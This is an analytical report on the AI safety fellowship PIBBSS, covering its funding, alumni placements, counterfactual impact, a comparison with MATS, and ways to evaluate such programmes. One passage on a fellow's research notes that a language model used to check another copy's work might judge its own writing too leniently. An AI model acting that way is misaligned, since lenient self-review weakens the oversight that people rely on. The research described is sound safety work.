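If money is late, a summer programme can admit fewer people or cancel a retreat, and nobody loses a job they had counted on. Research posts are harder to cut back. An organisation with nine months of money can't honestly guarantee a twelve-month contract, and one with twelve months can guarantee it to a few people only by cutting other spending. Kidd thought connectors, researchers who bridge theory and experiment, ideally needed 12 to 24 months of training. At PIBBSS's own rates, two years for each of the six affiliates it had in 2024 would have cost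 about $1.2 million, as much as the bare-bones budget for the whole organisation.

Earmarking adds to the problem. The $1.69 million from Open Philanthropy could have paid for about 17 years of affiliate time, but it was restricted to fellows. General support could pay for researchers, and most of it in 2025 depended on matching donations. If PIBBSS had claimed the full match, the pledge, the matched donations and the guaranteed $20,000 would have come to about $2 million, enough for a year at the rate of its main request.

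A permanent job is still possible, since small organisations do hire people on open-ended contracts and lay them off if a grant falls through. PIBBSS kept several of its own research staff for more than a year, and by spring 2026 it was advertising full-time research posts. But someone with a secure university job has to consider what happens when the grant ends, and PIBBSS could not offer much reassurance. Fernando Rosas avoided that risk by keeping his university posts, and the two-year postdoctoral jobs in Toronto reduce it.

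### Ryan Kidd's grant

Kidd's $25,000 was the minimum the appeal needed to go ahead on Manifund, and would have paid for half an affiliate's term. He chose that amount to give other donors time to consider the project. He said his money was "not very counterfactual", meaning that PIBBSS would probably have managed without it, given its large budget and track record. That budget looks less comfortable in light of Chen's figures for 2023.

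The first of his two main reasons for the grant concerned jobs. He wrote that connectors were hard to find and train, that this often took years, and that there was little demand for them on the AI safety job market. Yet the few who succeeded could have an outsized influence, and they usually built organisations, teams or grant programmes around themselves, so a connector's best prospect was often a job that did not exist yet. If he was right, PIBBSS was training people few employers were advertising for, and it could not afford to employ many of them itself.

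Kidd's second reason was that PIBBSS supported neglected research. He thought it mainly supported basic research that had a low chance of succeeding but might be critical if the more optimistic plans for alignment failed. One such plan was to build a moderately capable AI system that could do much of the remaining alignment research. He considered MATS's mixture of basic and applied research a better strategy overall. But AI companies and MATS already supported a good deal of applied work, so he thought it made sense for another organisation to specialise in basic research. He cited Shai's work on prediction, Martín Soto's on decision theory and Gabriel Weil's on liability law as successes.

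His worry that PIBBSS was giving up "weird ideas" for mainstream interpretability was also partly about money, since he thought the move might bring in more funding. But he noted that large funders had been moving away from agent foundations and interpretability, which suggests interpretability would not have been a very safe source of income.

He had not examined how PIBBSS selected applicants, but he doubted that its process was as good as it could be, because MATS had found selection hard. He urged PIBBSS to publish its methods and ask others in AI safety for feedback. Chen's reply on Manifund was friendly but addressed neither worry.

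The grant is a weaker independent endorsement than it first appears. Kidd said he didn't know how to evaluate speculative basic research and would rather defer to experts, and he suggested that PIBBSS was well placed to provide that expertise. Chen, who approved the project for Manifund, said he was generally deferring to Kidd. Kidd did know some of the people and their work, but the judgement that the research was promising still came largely from PIBBSS itself.

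### Has demand for connectors grown?

There seems to be no public count of jobs for connectors in 2025 or 2026. But if Kidd was right that connectors tend to create their own organisations, grants to such organisations are a reasonable substitute for that count. The table shows the amounts, including matching pledges, that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for four groups that do theory-heavy alignment research.

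| Group | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | $74,000 | None | $647,000 |
| Timaeus (singular learning theory) | $343,000 | $276,000 | $829,000 |
| Alignment of Complex Systems | $64,000 | $706,000 | $1,580,000 |
| Dovetail (agent foundations) | None | None | $1,019,000 |
| Total | $481,000 | $982,000 | $4,075,000 |

This is a large increase, even for a small and selective sample of groups. The fund's rounds were already growing, from about $19 million in recommendations in 2024 to $34 million in 2025. In 2026, more than half of the money for the four groups came from a second donor, Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who also finances Good Ventures. A total that depends this much on one new donor could fall as quickly as it rose. About $544,000 of the 2026 total also depended on matching.

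Leech wrote of a "theory revival" at around the same time. That is one person's impression, but it fits these figures. In 2024 Kidd described large funders turning away from agent foundations, and that trend seems at least to have weakened. A theoretically minded scientist leaving PIBBSS in 2026 probably had more places to apply than one leaving in 2024, though most were small and relied on some of the same donors as PIBBSS.

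Some of the new money went to people PIBBSS had helped get started. In 2026 the fund recommended more for Simplex than for PIBBSS's general support.

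## Where did the alumni go?

PrincInt advertises "73 alumni placed in government, AI safety labs, and universities" on its home page. In its call for the Cape Town fellowship, PIBBSS said that over 73 alumni had gone on to roles in government, AI safety labs, academia and independent research. Neither figure comes with names or a breakdown, so readers can't tell how many alumni work on AI safety and how many went back to the universities they came from.

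### What the 73 probably counts

The total of 73 probably covers everyone who had completed a PIBBSS fellowship by the end of 2025, with 50 fellows from the first three cohorts and 23 from that year. PIBBSS does not seem to have published the size of the 2025 cohort, but 23 would be unsurprising, since the cooperation track added a few places.

Alternatively, 73 may be only the number of people who found a suitable role, out of a larger total. The table shows how large the 2025 cohort would have been in that case.

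| Share of all fellows placed | Total fellows needed for 73 placements | Implied 2025 cohort |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 73 | 23 |
| 90% | 81 | 31 |
| 80% | 91 | 41 |
| 70% | 104 | 54 |

PIBBSS has not described any cohort much larger than 20. If even a fifth of its fellows had failed to find a role, the 2025 cohort would have been about twice the usual size. So either PIBBSS placed nearly all of them, or it uses "placed" to mean little more than finishing the fellowship.

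The total may also include some former affiliates. In its funding appeal, PIBBSS gave Simplex as an example of an organisation founded by alumni, but Simplex's founder, Adam Shai, was an affiliate, not a fellow. If about six of the 73 were affiliates, the 2025 cohort would have been about 17, which is also a normal size.

A placement rate near 100% would be less impressive than it sounds, because PIBBSS mainly recruits doctoral students, postdocs and professors, most of whom have a university post before they apply. An ecologist who spends a summer in London and then goes home to finish a thesis on grasslands could be counted as placed at a university. Yevgeny Liokumovich was already an assistant professor in Toronto when he became a fellow, and he kept that post. Most readers would take "placed" to mean that the programme helped someone into a new job, probably in AI safety, and the figure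 doesn't show how often that happened.

The two descriptions of the 73 don't quite match either. The home page puts them all in government, labs and universities, while the Cape Town call adds independent research, which usually means living on grants without an employer. If any of the 73 are independent researchers, the home page is wrong; otherwise, it's unclear why the call mentions independent research. The inconsistency is small, but it suggests that somebody chose a convenient phrase to go with the total without first sorting the alumni by job.

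### The employers PIBBSS has named

PIBBSS has been more specific about where its alumni work than about how many work there. Ammann and Nešić's review of the 2023 fellowship includes an early list, and PIBBSS's funding appeal has another. Principles of Intelligence used a shorter list to advertise the 2026 London fellowship, and the most recent list is in the Cape Town call.

| Document | Destinations of alumni |
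|---|---|
| 2023 review, February 2024 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Epoch, Alignment of Complex Systems, academic posts in AI safety |
| Funding appeal, current in January 2025 | UK AISI, Simplex, Apart, safety teams at Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Notice for London 2026 | AI safety labs, UK AISI, academia, independent research |
| Cape Town call, 2026 | Anthropic, UK AISI, Oxford, Harvard, Google, academia, their own safety organisations |

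Epoch is a research group that tracks trends in AI. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tests advanced models. It is the only government body on any of the lists, so "government" on the home page may refer to very few people.

Each name means that at least one alumnus worked there at some point. Somebody who moved from one company to another could account for two names, and such a move might explain OpenAI's absence from the latest list. The appeal specifies that alumni at Anthropic and OpenAI joined the safety teams, but the Cape Town call doesn't specify what alumni do at Google or Harvard.

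Gavin Leech wrote on the Manifund page that the impressive newcomers he meets in AI safety often turn out to have entered the field, or turned professional, through PIBBSS. This is informal evidence that alumni are common there, but he had volunteered on the PIBBSS admissions team, so he was more likely than most people to recognise them.

### Nine fellows with a known post

The names of individual fellows are a better starting point, although the public record is limited. PIBBSS listed all the 2023 and 2024 fellows in its reviews of those years. In its 2022 review, it named no fellows and sent readers to its website for the list.

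The next table includes fellows whose positions PIBBSS or a later employer has stated publicly. It gives each fellow's most recent stated position, but some date from 2024, so those fellows may have moved since.

| Latest stated post | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI company, including AI testing | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Government institute | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety or governance non-profit | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
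| Founder | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| University, with some AI safety research | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| University, without AI safety research | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Paid research role at PIBBSS | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A move or plan, but no employer | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| No destination in PIBBSS's accounts | 18 | 13 | 8 | 39 |
| Fellows in cohort | 20 | 18 | 12 | 50 |

Nine of the 50 fellows (18%) have a stated post, and all nine posts have some connection to AI safety. The 39 people in the second-last row may still be in the field, and many of them probably have professional pages that would show what they do now. PIBBSS's own lists imply that some do work in AI safety. For example, PIBBSS told funders that alumni had joined UK AISI, but the table shows nobody at a government institute. The share of the 50 fellows who still do some safety work could therefore be anywhere from 18% to nearly all.

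The nine are also a biased sample. Five of them appear in the table because they wrote a testimonial for the home page, and PIBBSS would be unlikely to ask for one from someone who went back to chemistry and lost interest in AI. The table shows no alumni in university posts without safety research, but there are almost certainly some, because many people with university careers are likely to return to their old work after a three-month programme.

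The 2022 cohort would be the most useful one to follow because its members have had four years to stay in alignment or leave it. At the end of 2022, PIBBSS wrote that one concern about the programme had been that people from such distant fields might be less likely to commit to alignment in the long term. Its experience had not confirmed this concern, but it said it was largely too early to tell. There seems to be no later public follow-up of that cohort.

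About five months after the 2023 fellowship, Ammann and Nešić reported that they were pleasantly surprised by the fellows' lasting commitment. Some had joined Apart, the Transformative Futures Institute or Astra, another AI safety programme. Others had published relevant work, taught university courses on AI safety or become PIBBSS affiliates. Ammann and Nešić did not say how many fellows had done each, and one person could have done several.

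### Companies and safety organisations

Jan Kirchner, a neuroscientist who is now a researcher at Anthropic, credits PIBBSS with the environment he needed to move into alignment. PrincInt quotes him on its home page but does not call him a fellow or give a year. In 2023 he mentored Nischal Mainali, a fellow who applied geometric methods from neuroscience to language models. Kirchner's testimonial implies that he was a fellow himself. If so, he was almost certainly in the 2022 cohort, the only earlier one, and the table counts him there.

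His career is probably close to what the founders hoped for. He applied his knowledge of one kind of network to the study of another, found a job at a leading AI company and, though PIBBSS did not employ him, came back to help a newcomer with a similar background. In feedback that PIBBSS later quoted to funders, he said he strongly believed Mainali's findings were important for interpretability researchers.

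Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier, from the 2023 cohort, went to Apart Research, which later ran a hackathon with PIBBSS and Simplex. Ammann and Nešić mentioned that a fellow from that year had joined Apart without saying who, but his work there is public. His projects as a fellow were already about AI systems and had little to do with living things. He tested whether language models could recognise text they had written themselves. If developers use one copy of a model to check another's work, a copy that recognises its own writing might judge it too leniently. He also criticised a well-known test of ethical behaviour in language models, and examined how evaluations of models are supposed to make AI safer.

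Matthew Lutz, who had studied army ants, joined Advai, a company that tests AI systems, where he continued to study groups of language models. He is the clearest case of a biologist who found a job working on the same question he had studied as a fellow.

Matthew Clarke may be another, but the evidence does not confirm a job. PIBBSS's 2024 review described his move from biomedical research to AI safety as highly valuable but did not name an employer. The table therefore lists him with Shaun Raviv, whose fellowship was preparation for journalism about AI safety.

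As a 2023 fellow, Eleni Angelou ran experiments on how easily people could steer language models by changing the prompt. She then wrote about studying such models through their behaviour alone, as in behavioural psychology, and by looking inside them, as in neuroscience. PrincInt lists her next known post, more than two years after her fellowship, as a winter 2026 fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI. That position is also temporary, which shows that an alumna can remain in the field for years without a permanent job in it.

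Of the nine, only Guillaume Corlouer, the 2023 fellow who seems to have become an affiliate, is known to have gone on to a paid research role at PIBBSS. Ammann and Nešić wrote that fellows, in the plural, had become affiliates, so there may have been others.

Joel Christoph, who was doing a doctorate in economics, also belongs in this group but not in the table. He calls himself the founder of 10Billion.org and says the fellowship sharpened his research agenda and led to publishable work. He isn't on the 2023 or 2024 lists, so he was a fellow in either 2022 or 2025. He may be one of the alumni who PIBBSS says started their own safety organisations, but PrincInt's page doesn't explain what 10Billion.org does.

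### Fellows who work in universities

Agustín Martínez Suñé came to the 2024 fellowship from a doctorate in computer science. His project was about AI agents, language models that take actions as well as answer questions. A language model can turn a vague request into a list of steps, but nobody can guarantee that the steps are safe. Automated planning, an older branch of computer science, searches for a sequence of actions that meets precisely stated conditions. He combined language models with automated planning in a framework meant to give measurable safety guarantees.

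PIBBSS reported at the end of 2024 that he had received an informal postdoctoral offer from a top university. The offer seems to have led to a job, since PrincInt now lists him as a postdoctoral research associate at Oxford. He had also begun setting up an AI safety scholarship programme for Argentina. He was already a computer scientist, though, so the move into alignment was a smaller change for him than it would be for a biologist.

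Gabriel Weil was an assistant professor of law when he joined the 2023 cohort and still is, at Touro University. He is also a non-resident senior fellow at the Institute for Law & AI and joined PIBBSS's board in 2024. He changed research subjects, using his fellowship to work out how courts could make AI developers pay for the risks they create.

Courts award damages only after harm has occurred. After an AI catastrophe, the developer may be bankrupt or there may be no working court to sue in, so the threat of a lawsuit gives developers too little reason to be careful. Weil proposed strict liability, which makes developers pay for harm even if they took reasonable care, together with punitive damages for risks too large to insure.

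If a system caused $10 million of damage in an accident that had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion, the expected cost of the larger disaster would be $100 million. Under Weil's approach, a court could add a sum of that order to the $10 million, so the developer would pay for the risk it took as well as the damage it did. Legislators or judges would still have to adopt the idea, and someone would have to estimate the probability of the larger disaster. But developing the proposal took legal expertise, and Weil could do it without leaving his law school.

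Daniel Herrmann, a 2022 fellow, is now an assistant professor of philosophy at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. He says that the people he met and his experience as a fellow still influence how he thinks about his work, and that connecting academic philosophy with AI safety is a large part of how he tries to make a difference. His own description doesn't show how much of his research is about AI, but it is one of the few public statements by a member of the first cohort several years after the fellowship.

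Liokumovich stayed in Toronto and turned to singular learning theory, which he had studied as a fellow. PIBBSS expected him to keep collaborating with researchers who use the theory to study neural networks.

PIBBSS has not publicly named a biologist or physicist who returned to their old field full-time. The closest example is the 2022 project on adaptive motivation, which appeared at a cognitive science conference two years later and so reached psychologists as much as AI researchers. PIBBSS also noted that Aron Vallinder's 2024 project, on how cooperation evolves among language models, fit his existing research direction.

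Alumni who return to a university can stay involved in AI alignment part-time, which a table of employers does not show. One 2022 fellow planned a workshop on AI risk for the 2023 conference on artificial life, a field that studies lifelike behaviour in simulations, machines and chemical systems. The workshop took place, and an alumnus helped lead it. Three other 2022 fellows were writing an introduction to AI risk for physicists and biologists. A scientist who does this kind of work can reach colleagues who don't read LessWrong, and may persuade them more easily from a post in their own department than from a job at an AI company.

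### Scientists compared with philosophers and social scientists

PIBBSS has not reported career outcomes by field. The nine known posts allow a rough comparison, using estimates of each fellow's background.

| Background | Fellows, 2022 to 2024 | With a stated post | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural and brain sciences, mathematics, computing | about 30 | 5 | 17% |
| Philosophy, law, economics, computational social science | about 17 | 3 | 18% |
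| AI research or journalism, with no other field evident | about 3 | 1 | about a third |

The first two shares are almost equal, but one more name in either group would change that. They also measure how often PIBBSS or an employer has mentioned someone's job, not how often people stayed in AI safety. They therefore can't show whether scientists were more or less likely to stay than philosophers.

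The kind of post alumni take may depend on their original field. Kirchner and Lutz, who had studied brains and ants, now work for companies, and Clarke also left his old subject. Weil and Herrmann are professors in the disciplines they started from. One plausible reason is that law schools and philosophy departments can count work on AI liability or rational agents towards promotion, because it is still law or philosophy. A cancer biologist who studies the inside of language models is no longer producing cancer research, and sooner or later needs a different employer or grant.

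If that is right, the dividing line is whether a fellow's home department will accept the new work as its own, and it doesn't fall neatly between the sciences and the humanities. Liokumovich, a mathematician, could stay where he was because a theorem about singular models is still mathematics. Angelou, whose project drew on the philosophy of science, took a fellowship at a governance institute. This is only a guess from nine people, most of whom PIBBSS chose to feature, but it would matter for recruitment. PIBBSS can bring in a law professor for one summer and rely on the law school to pay the salary afterwards, whereas a biologist who changes subject needs someone in AI safety to hire them.

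## Would these scientists have reached AI safety without PIBBSS?

A list of where alumni work can't show how many of them PIBBSS brought into AI safety, because some would have got there anyway. Measuring the programme's effect requires estimating the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened to the same people without it.

Applicants partly select themselves, since a neuroscientist who applies to spend a summer on alignment research already thinks the subject may be worth three months. The organisers then pick the applicants who look most promising, and such people tend to do well wherever they go. Successes are also easier to trace, because an alumna at Anthropic is likely to appear in a funding appeal, while one who returned to her earlier field probably won't. A programme could therefore have an impressive list of alumni without having changed anyone's career.

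### What the first fellows already knew

The best evidence that PIBBSS made a difference is in a footnote to its review of the 2022 fellowship. PIBBSS wrote that six of the 20 fellows had negligible prior exposure to AI risk and alignment, ten had heard of the subject but had not encountered the technical discussion, and only four had encountered that discussion. The six were almost certainly not on their way to a career in alignment, since ChatGPT had not yet come out and a biologist could easily work for a year without encountering the topic.

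PIBBSS believed that it had a significant counterfactual impact on 12 of the 20, mainly because many of them had known little or nothing about AI risk beforehand. That is a reasonable argument, but it doesn't show what they did afterwards, since a fellow could learn a lot about AI risk in a summer and then return to their earlier research. Some fellows had since changed their research direction or career, some had taken jobs, and some were helping to build the field, but PIBBSS did not say how many had done each.

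The figure also depends on the organisers' judgement a few months after the programme ended, and they could have missed people. A fellow who already knew the technical arguments might have needed a stipend and a mentor more than an introduction.

PIBBSS does not seem to have published the same breakdown for any later cohort, which is a pity because it is easy to collect and hard to exaggerate much.

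### The career changes PIBBSS has claimed

For 2023, Ammann and Nešić believed that they had achieved better outcomes than the year before "in terms of counterfactual transitions into AI risk research", but they gave no number for either year. The first highlight they listed was the move into the field of Gabriel Weil, the law professor who wrote about liability for AI developers. He wrote his paper as a fellow, so PIBBSS clearly contributed to it. It is harder to say whether he would have turned to AI liability a year or two later without the fellowship, since it is a natural subject for a scholar of tort law.

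PIBBSS made three specific claims about the 2024 fellows:

- Agustín Martínez Suñé, who works on safety guarantees for AI agents, received a postdoctoral offer "as a direct result of the Fellowship".
- Matthew Clarke's move from biomedical research had "high counterfactual value".
- Yevgeny Liokumovich's turn to singular learning theory "may not have otherwise happened".

The claim about Liokumovich is the most careful and probably the easiest to believe. As a geometer with a secure post in Toronto, Liokumovich had no need to look for a new field. Martínez Suñé was a computer scientist finishing a doctorate, and such people often get postdoctoral offers. The fellowship may well have led to the job he took, but without it he could have found another, perhaps also in AI safety.

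In the same review, PIBBSS described Aron Vallinder's research on cooperation among language models as "aligned with his existing trajectory". His case shows that a fellow can have a productive summer without changing direction, so research output is a poor measure of the programme's effect on careers.

The most useful testimony comes from Fernando Rosas, a complex-systems scientist who became an affiliate. Most of the others describe what they gained, but Rosas also described what had stopped him. He had already looked at AI and seen no way to start on the questions that interested him, until he went to a PIBBSS retreat. This is close to a first-hand account of what would have happened without PIBBSS. But he was never a fellow, so his case supports short events for established scientists more than it supports the fellowship. PIBBSS also chose to quote him in an appeal to funders.

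### What the mentors thought

Experienced alignment researchers are scarce, so a programme that takes up their time as mentors could slow the field down even while bringing in new people. PIBBSS therefore asked its 2022 mentors how the fellowship compared with what they would otherwise have done with their time. Ten of the 14 mentors answered. Six said the fellowship was strictly better, two said it was equally good, and the other two presumably thought it was worse.

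At least six of the 14 gained by taking part. They mentioned new perspectives from their fellows, possible collaborators and progress on a shared project. The organisers also counted three to five long-term collaborations among fellows and mentors.

The 2023 review quotes satisfied mentors but contains no figures. In 2024, most of the mentors surveyed rated the work as more useful than what they typically do, and eight of nine said they were "pretty likely" or "somewhat likely" to want to mentor again. PIBBSS did not report how many gave each answer, and "somewhat likely" is rather lukewarm.

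These surveys suggest that the fellowship took little away from alignment research. They can't show whether the fellows needed it, because mentors usually don't know what a fellow would otherwise have done that summer. People who agree to supervise a neuroscientist or an ecologist are also likely to already favor bringing such scientists into the field.

### Recruits who were already on their way

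Some fellows were already close to AI safety before they applied. PIBBSS thanked Guillaume Corlouer, a 2023 fellow, for help with the 2022 programme. Another 2023 fellow, quoted anonymously, said the experience had made them "more confident about working in alignment", which suggests they were already considering it.

Some outside evidence comes from *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, in which Christopher Clay examined the LinkedIn profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships. Of the 31 from PIBBSS, five (16%) had done another AI safety fellowship first, compared with 12% across all nine, and three did another afterwards. Judging by their profiles, PIBBSS was the first such fellowship for most of them. But Clay included only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, and he noted that people are less likely to list less competitive programmes, so the true share who had done an earlier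 fellowship is probably higher.

Scientists could also reach AI safety without PIBBSS. Lauren Greenspan, the physicist who later led its renormalization work, took part in an online MATS training programme before PIBBSS hired her. A persuasive person who knows which mathematicians to approach may sometimes do as much as a fellowship. Dan Murfet, a mathematician, entered the field because Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who now sits on PIBBSS's board, sought him out. PIBBSS credits that contact with starting developmental interpretability, the research programme at Timaeus that uses singular learning theory to study how neural networks learn.

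AI Safety Camp, which began in 2018, is the oldest of the organised alternatives. It is also the best comparison for PIBBSS's claim of 12 in 20, because it paid for an outside assessment. Arb Research identified 8 of 101 participants who had plausibly changed their career path towards AI safety after attending. In Arb's survey, four of 24 respondents called the camp pivotal, and another eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already taking. Arb estimated that a future camp would convert 5–10% of its participants.

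PIBBSS's 60% is six to twelve times as high. Part of the gap may be real, since the camp attracts people who are already interested and so have less room to change. But Arb counted career changes, while PIBBSS counted "significant" impact, which it didn't define. If an outside assessor applied Arb's standard to the 2022 fellows, the number would probably fall well below 12.

The Dovetail fellowship, a small programme in agent foundations, would not have suited most PIBBSS recruits. It received 14 applications and ended up with four fellows, one of whom had worked with the organiser before. According to *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship*, many applicants already belonged to the community around agent foundations and LessWrong. The organiser turned some people down because their career stage or mathematical level was too high for him to help them, so a professor like Liokumovich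 might not have got in. He found that getting people up to speed took most of the first three months, which is the length of the whole PIBBSS fellowship.

There are more alternatives to PIBBSS now than there were in 2022. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, a 2026 guide for programmes, places PIBBSS in the most competitive group alongside MATS, Astra and the Iliad Fellowship, which only began in 2026. A physicist whom PIBBSS rejects this year therefore has somewhere else to go, so accepting one probably makes less difference than it did for the first cohort. The case for PIBBSS is stronger for evolutionary biologists, who still have few other options.

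### How PIBBSS compares with MATS

MATS is the obvious benchmark because it is much larger and publishes more. Its programme has grown from 10 weeks in 2024 to 12, so it is now about as long as the PIBBSS fellowship, but the two still recruit rather different people.

| | PIBBSS | MATS |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 3 months | 12 weeks |
| Stipend, summer 2026 | $12,000, plus housing support | $15,000, plus housing |
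| Seniority | Typically late-stage doctoral students and postdocs (2023) | 10% had a doctorate (winter 2023–24) |
| Starting point for the project | The fellow's expertise and interests | The mentor's research |
| People trained | Probably 73 by the end of 2025 | 446 by the call for summer 2026 |
| Published outcome | 73 "placed", with no breakdown | About 80% working in AI safety or security |

Ryan Kidd of MATS wrote in 2024 that the program selected people to fit established mentors' preferences, not for their original research ideas. A scientist with an unusual idea might therefore not interest any mentor at MATS. The contrast with PIBBSS was less sharp in its first year, when mentors proposed the projects.

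The selection rules for summer 2026 make this more concrete. About 2,200 people applied, and MATS made around 120 offers. As MATS (2026) explained in *Where do MATS alumni go?*, applicants to the empirical track (the one for experimental work) received a combined score:

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Half of the technical score was for machine-learning engineering, 30% for software engineering and 20% for mathematics. MATS then multiplied the research score by 1 if the applicant's experience matched the projects directly, 0.85 if it was adjacent, and 0.60 if it was distant. An ecologist who scored 90 out of 100 for research skills would lose 18 points from the total for coming from a distant field, and would probably lose more on engineering. The top 600 or so then applied to individual mentors.

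This is a sensible way to choose people for experiments on language models, but it means many of the scientists PIBBSS was set up to find would have struggled to get into MATS by that route. The formula is for one track in one year, and MATS also has a theory track, which would suit mathematicians better.

The published outcomes are much harder to compare. In its call for summer 2026, MATS said that about 80% of alumni now work directly in AI safety or security and around 10% have co-founded AI safety start-ups. An earlier call gave the same 80% for people who graduated before 2025, which leaves out recent alumni who may still be looking for work. PIBBSS counts universities as destinations without saying what its alumni do there. A physicist who returns to a permanent post and spends a day a week on alignment might count as a success for PIBBSS but not necessarily for MATS.

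MATS's detailed data may also be unreliable. They come from a survey of alumni in the third quarter of 2025, which received 123 responses. The table shows between 83% and 100% of each cohort at AI safety organisations, but the accompanying text gives 50–80% or more. For one recent cohort, the table shows 94% at AI safety organisations and 100% at frontier AI companies, so the categories must overlap or contain an error. MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni are more likely to respond, and suggests treating the results as an upper bound.

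Even with perfect data, the programme with the higher percentage of alumni in AI safety would not necessarily have the larger effect. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of MATS alumni work in AI safety and 65% would have done so anyway, while the figures for PIBBSS are 40% and 10%. MATS would look twice as successful, but it would have changed the careers of only 15% of its alumni, compared with 30% for PIBBSS.

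Many people at MATS seem to have already been committed to alignment. In the winter of 2023–24, 24% of participants told MATS that without the programme they might have done alignment research independently, without a mentor, and 21% mentioned working at a technology company on something other than alignment. Participants could choose more than one answer. PIBBSS doesn't seem to have published answers to a similar question. Kidd's defence is that MATS mainly aims to get talented people into the field faster, not to recruit only those who would otherwise have stayed away.

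The two programmes also claim some of the same successes. Both list Simplex, co-founded by the former PIBBSS affiliate Adam Shai, among the organisations their alumni started. Both claims may be accurate if different people at Simplex passed through each programme, but adding the two lists together would count Simplex twice. Timaeus is a similar case. PIBBSS credits its board member with finding Murfet, while Kidd quoted Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus in support of MATS. Hoogland thought that something like their research programme would probably have existed anyway, but more than a year later.

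### Following up the people who missed out

The most practical way to estimate PIBBSS's effect is to find out what became of applicants who almost got in. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) reviewed 17 training programmes, including PIBBSS and MATS, and found that none had published a comparison group or any follow-up of rejected applicants. Programmes that discussed what participants would have done otherwise relied on asking them. Yet all 17 score their applicants, reject most of them, and keep their contact details.

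Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist with no stake in the programmes, proposed a regression discontinuity study, which would compare applicants ranked just above a programme's cut-off for acceptance with those just below it. The two groups should be nearly the same on average, so a sudden difference in later careers at the cut-off is probably due to the programme. She suggested checking who was working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision, with publications as a second measure. Both are mostly public, so the study would not need a survey, but the programmes would need applicants' consent or another legal basis for using their scores.

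The method assumes that rankings near the cut-off are close to arbitrary. As evidence, Thomas-Walters cited a senior researcher who rated the promise of 60 junior AI safety researchers and later rated them again. The average rating barely changed, but the changes in individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.37 points out of ten. A rater with that much uncertainty can tell strong applicants from weak ones but can't reliably tell the twentieth-best from the twenty-first.

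A single PIBBSS cohort would be too small for a convincing comparison. PIBBSS interviewed about 40 people in 2022 and took 20, which leaves roughly 20 who came close. If 12 of the fellows and eight of the others now worked in AI safety, the difference could easily be luck. With 73 people in each group, the same 60% and 40% would be fairly convincing. PIBBSS would have to combine several years, or pool its data with other programmes, as Thomas-Walters recommended for the field. Pooling would enlarge the sample, but the result would mostly describe MATS and its many younger, more technical applicants.

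A second problem is that most of a programme's value may come from a few exceptional people. A commenter who had worked with ML4Good, another training programme, expected that the best three participants in a group of 15 would often matter more than the other 12 combined. Nobody comparable to those three gets rejected, so the study would miss them. Thomas-Walters answered a similar point from another commenter by saying that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to enter the field without help. That is probably true of MATS but less convincing for PIBBSS, where the best recruit may be a distinguished scientist who has never thought about alignment.

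Some rejected applicants will keep trying. In *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, MATS reported that 569 of its roughly 2,200 applicants for summer 2026 had applied before. Some of the applicants PIBBSS narrowly rejected will have joined MATS or AI Safety Camp, or returned to PIBBSS a year later. Their paths after rejection are useful for judging PIBBSS because they are close to what the fellows would have done without a place. They would make the programme look less effective only to the extent that the other routes work.

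Kidd objected to another commenter's suggestion of randomising admissions, saying that MATS's volunteer mentors choose their own fellows and that the most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear. Thomas-Walters pointed out that her design uses decisions programmes have already made, so it needs no change to admissions. Kidd also said that Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy, had examined MATS's impact in detail several times without publishing the results, and that he expected it had done the same for its other large grantees. If so, there may be a private assessment of PIBBSS, which received about $1.7 million from the same funder in 2025.

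A study of this kind would not show whether someone else would have done the work just as well. Another good candidate could probably fill a job at an AI company, so the field gains less from placing an alumnus there than it appears to. Fewer people worked on liability, so a replacement for Weil would have been harder to find.

ML4Good responded to the review by publishing its own impact assessment and said it would aim to include a comparison group for its next cohort. PIBBSS does not seem to have announced anything similar. It could start by checking how many of the roughly 20 people it interviewed but did not accept in 2022 have entered AI safety in the four years since.
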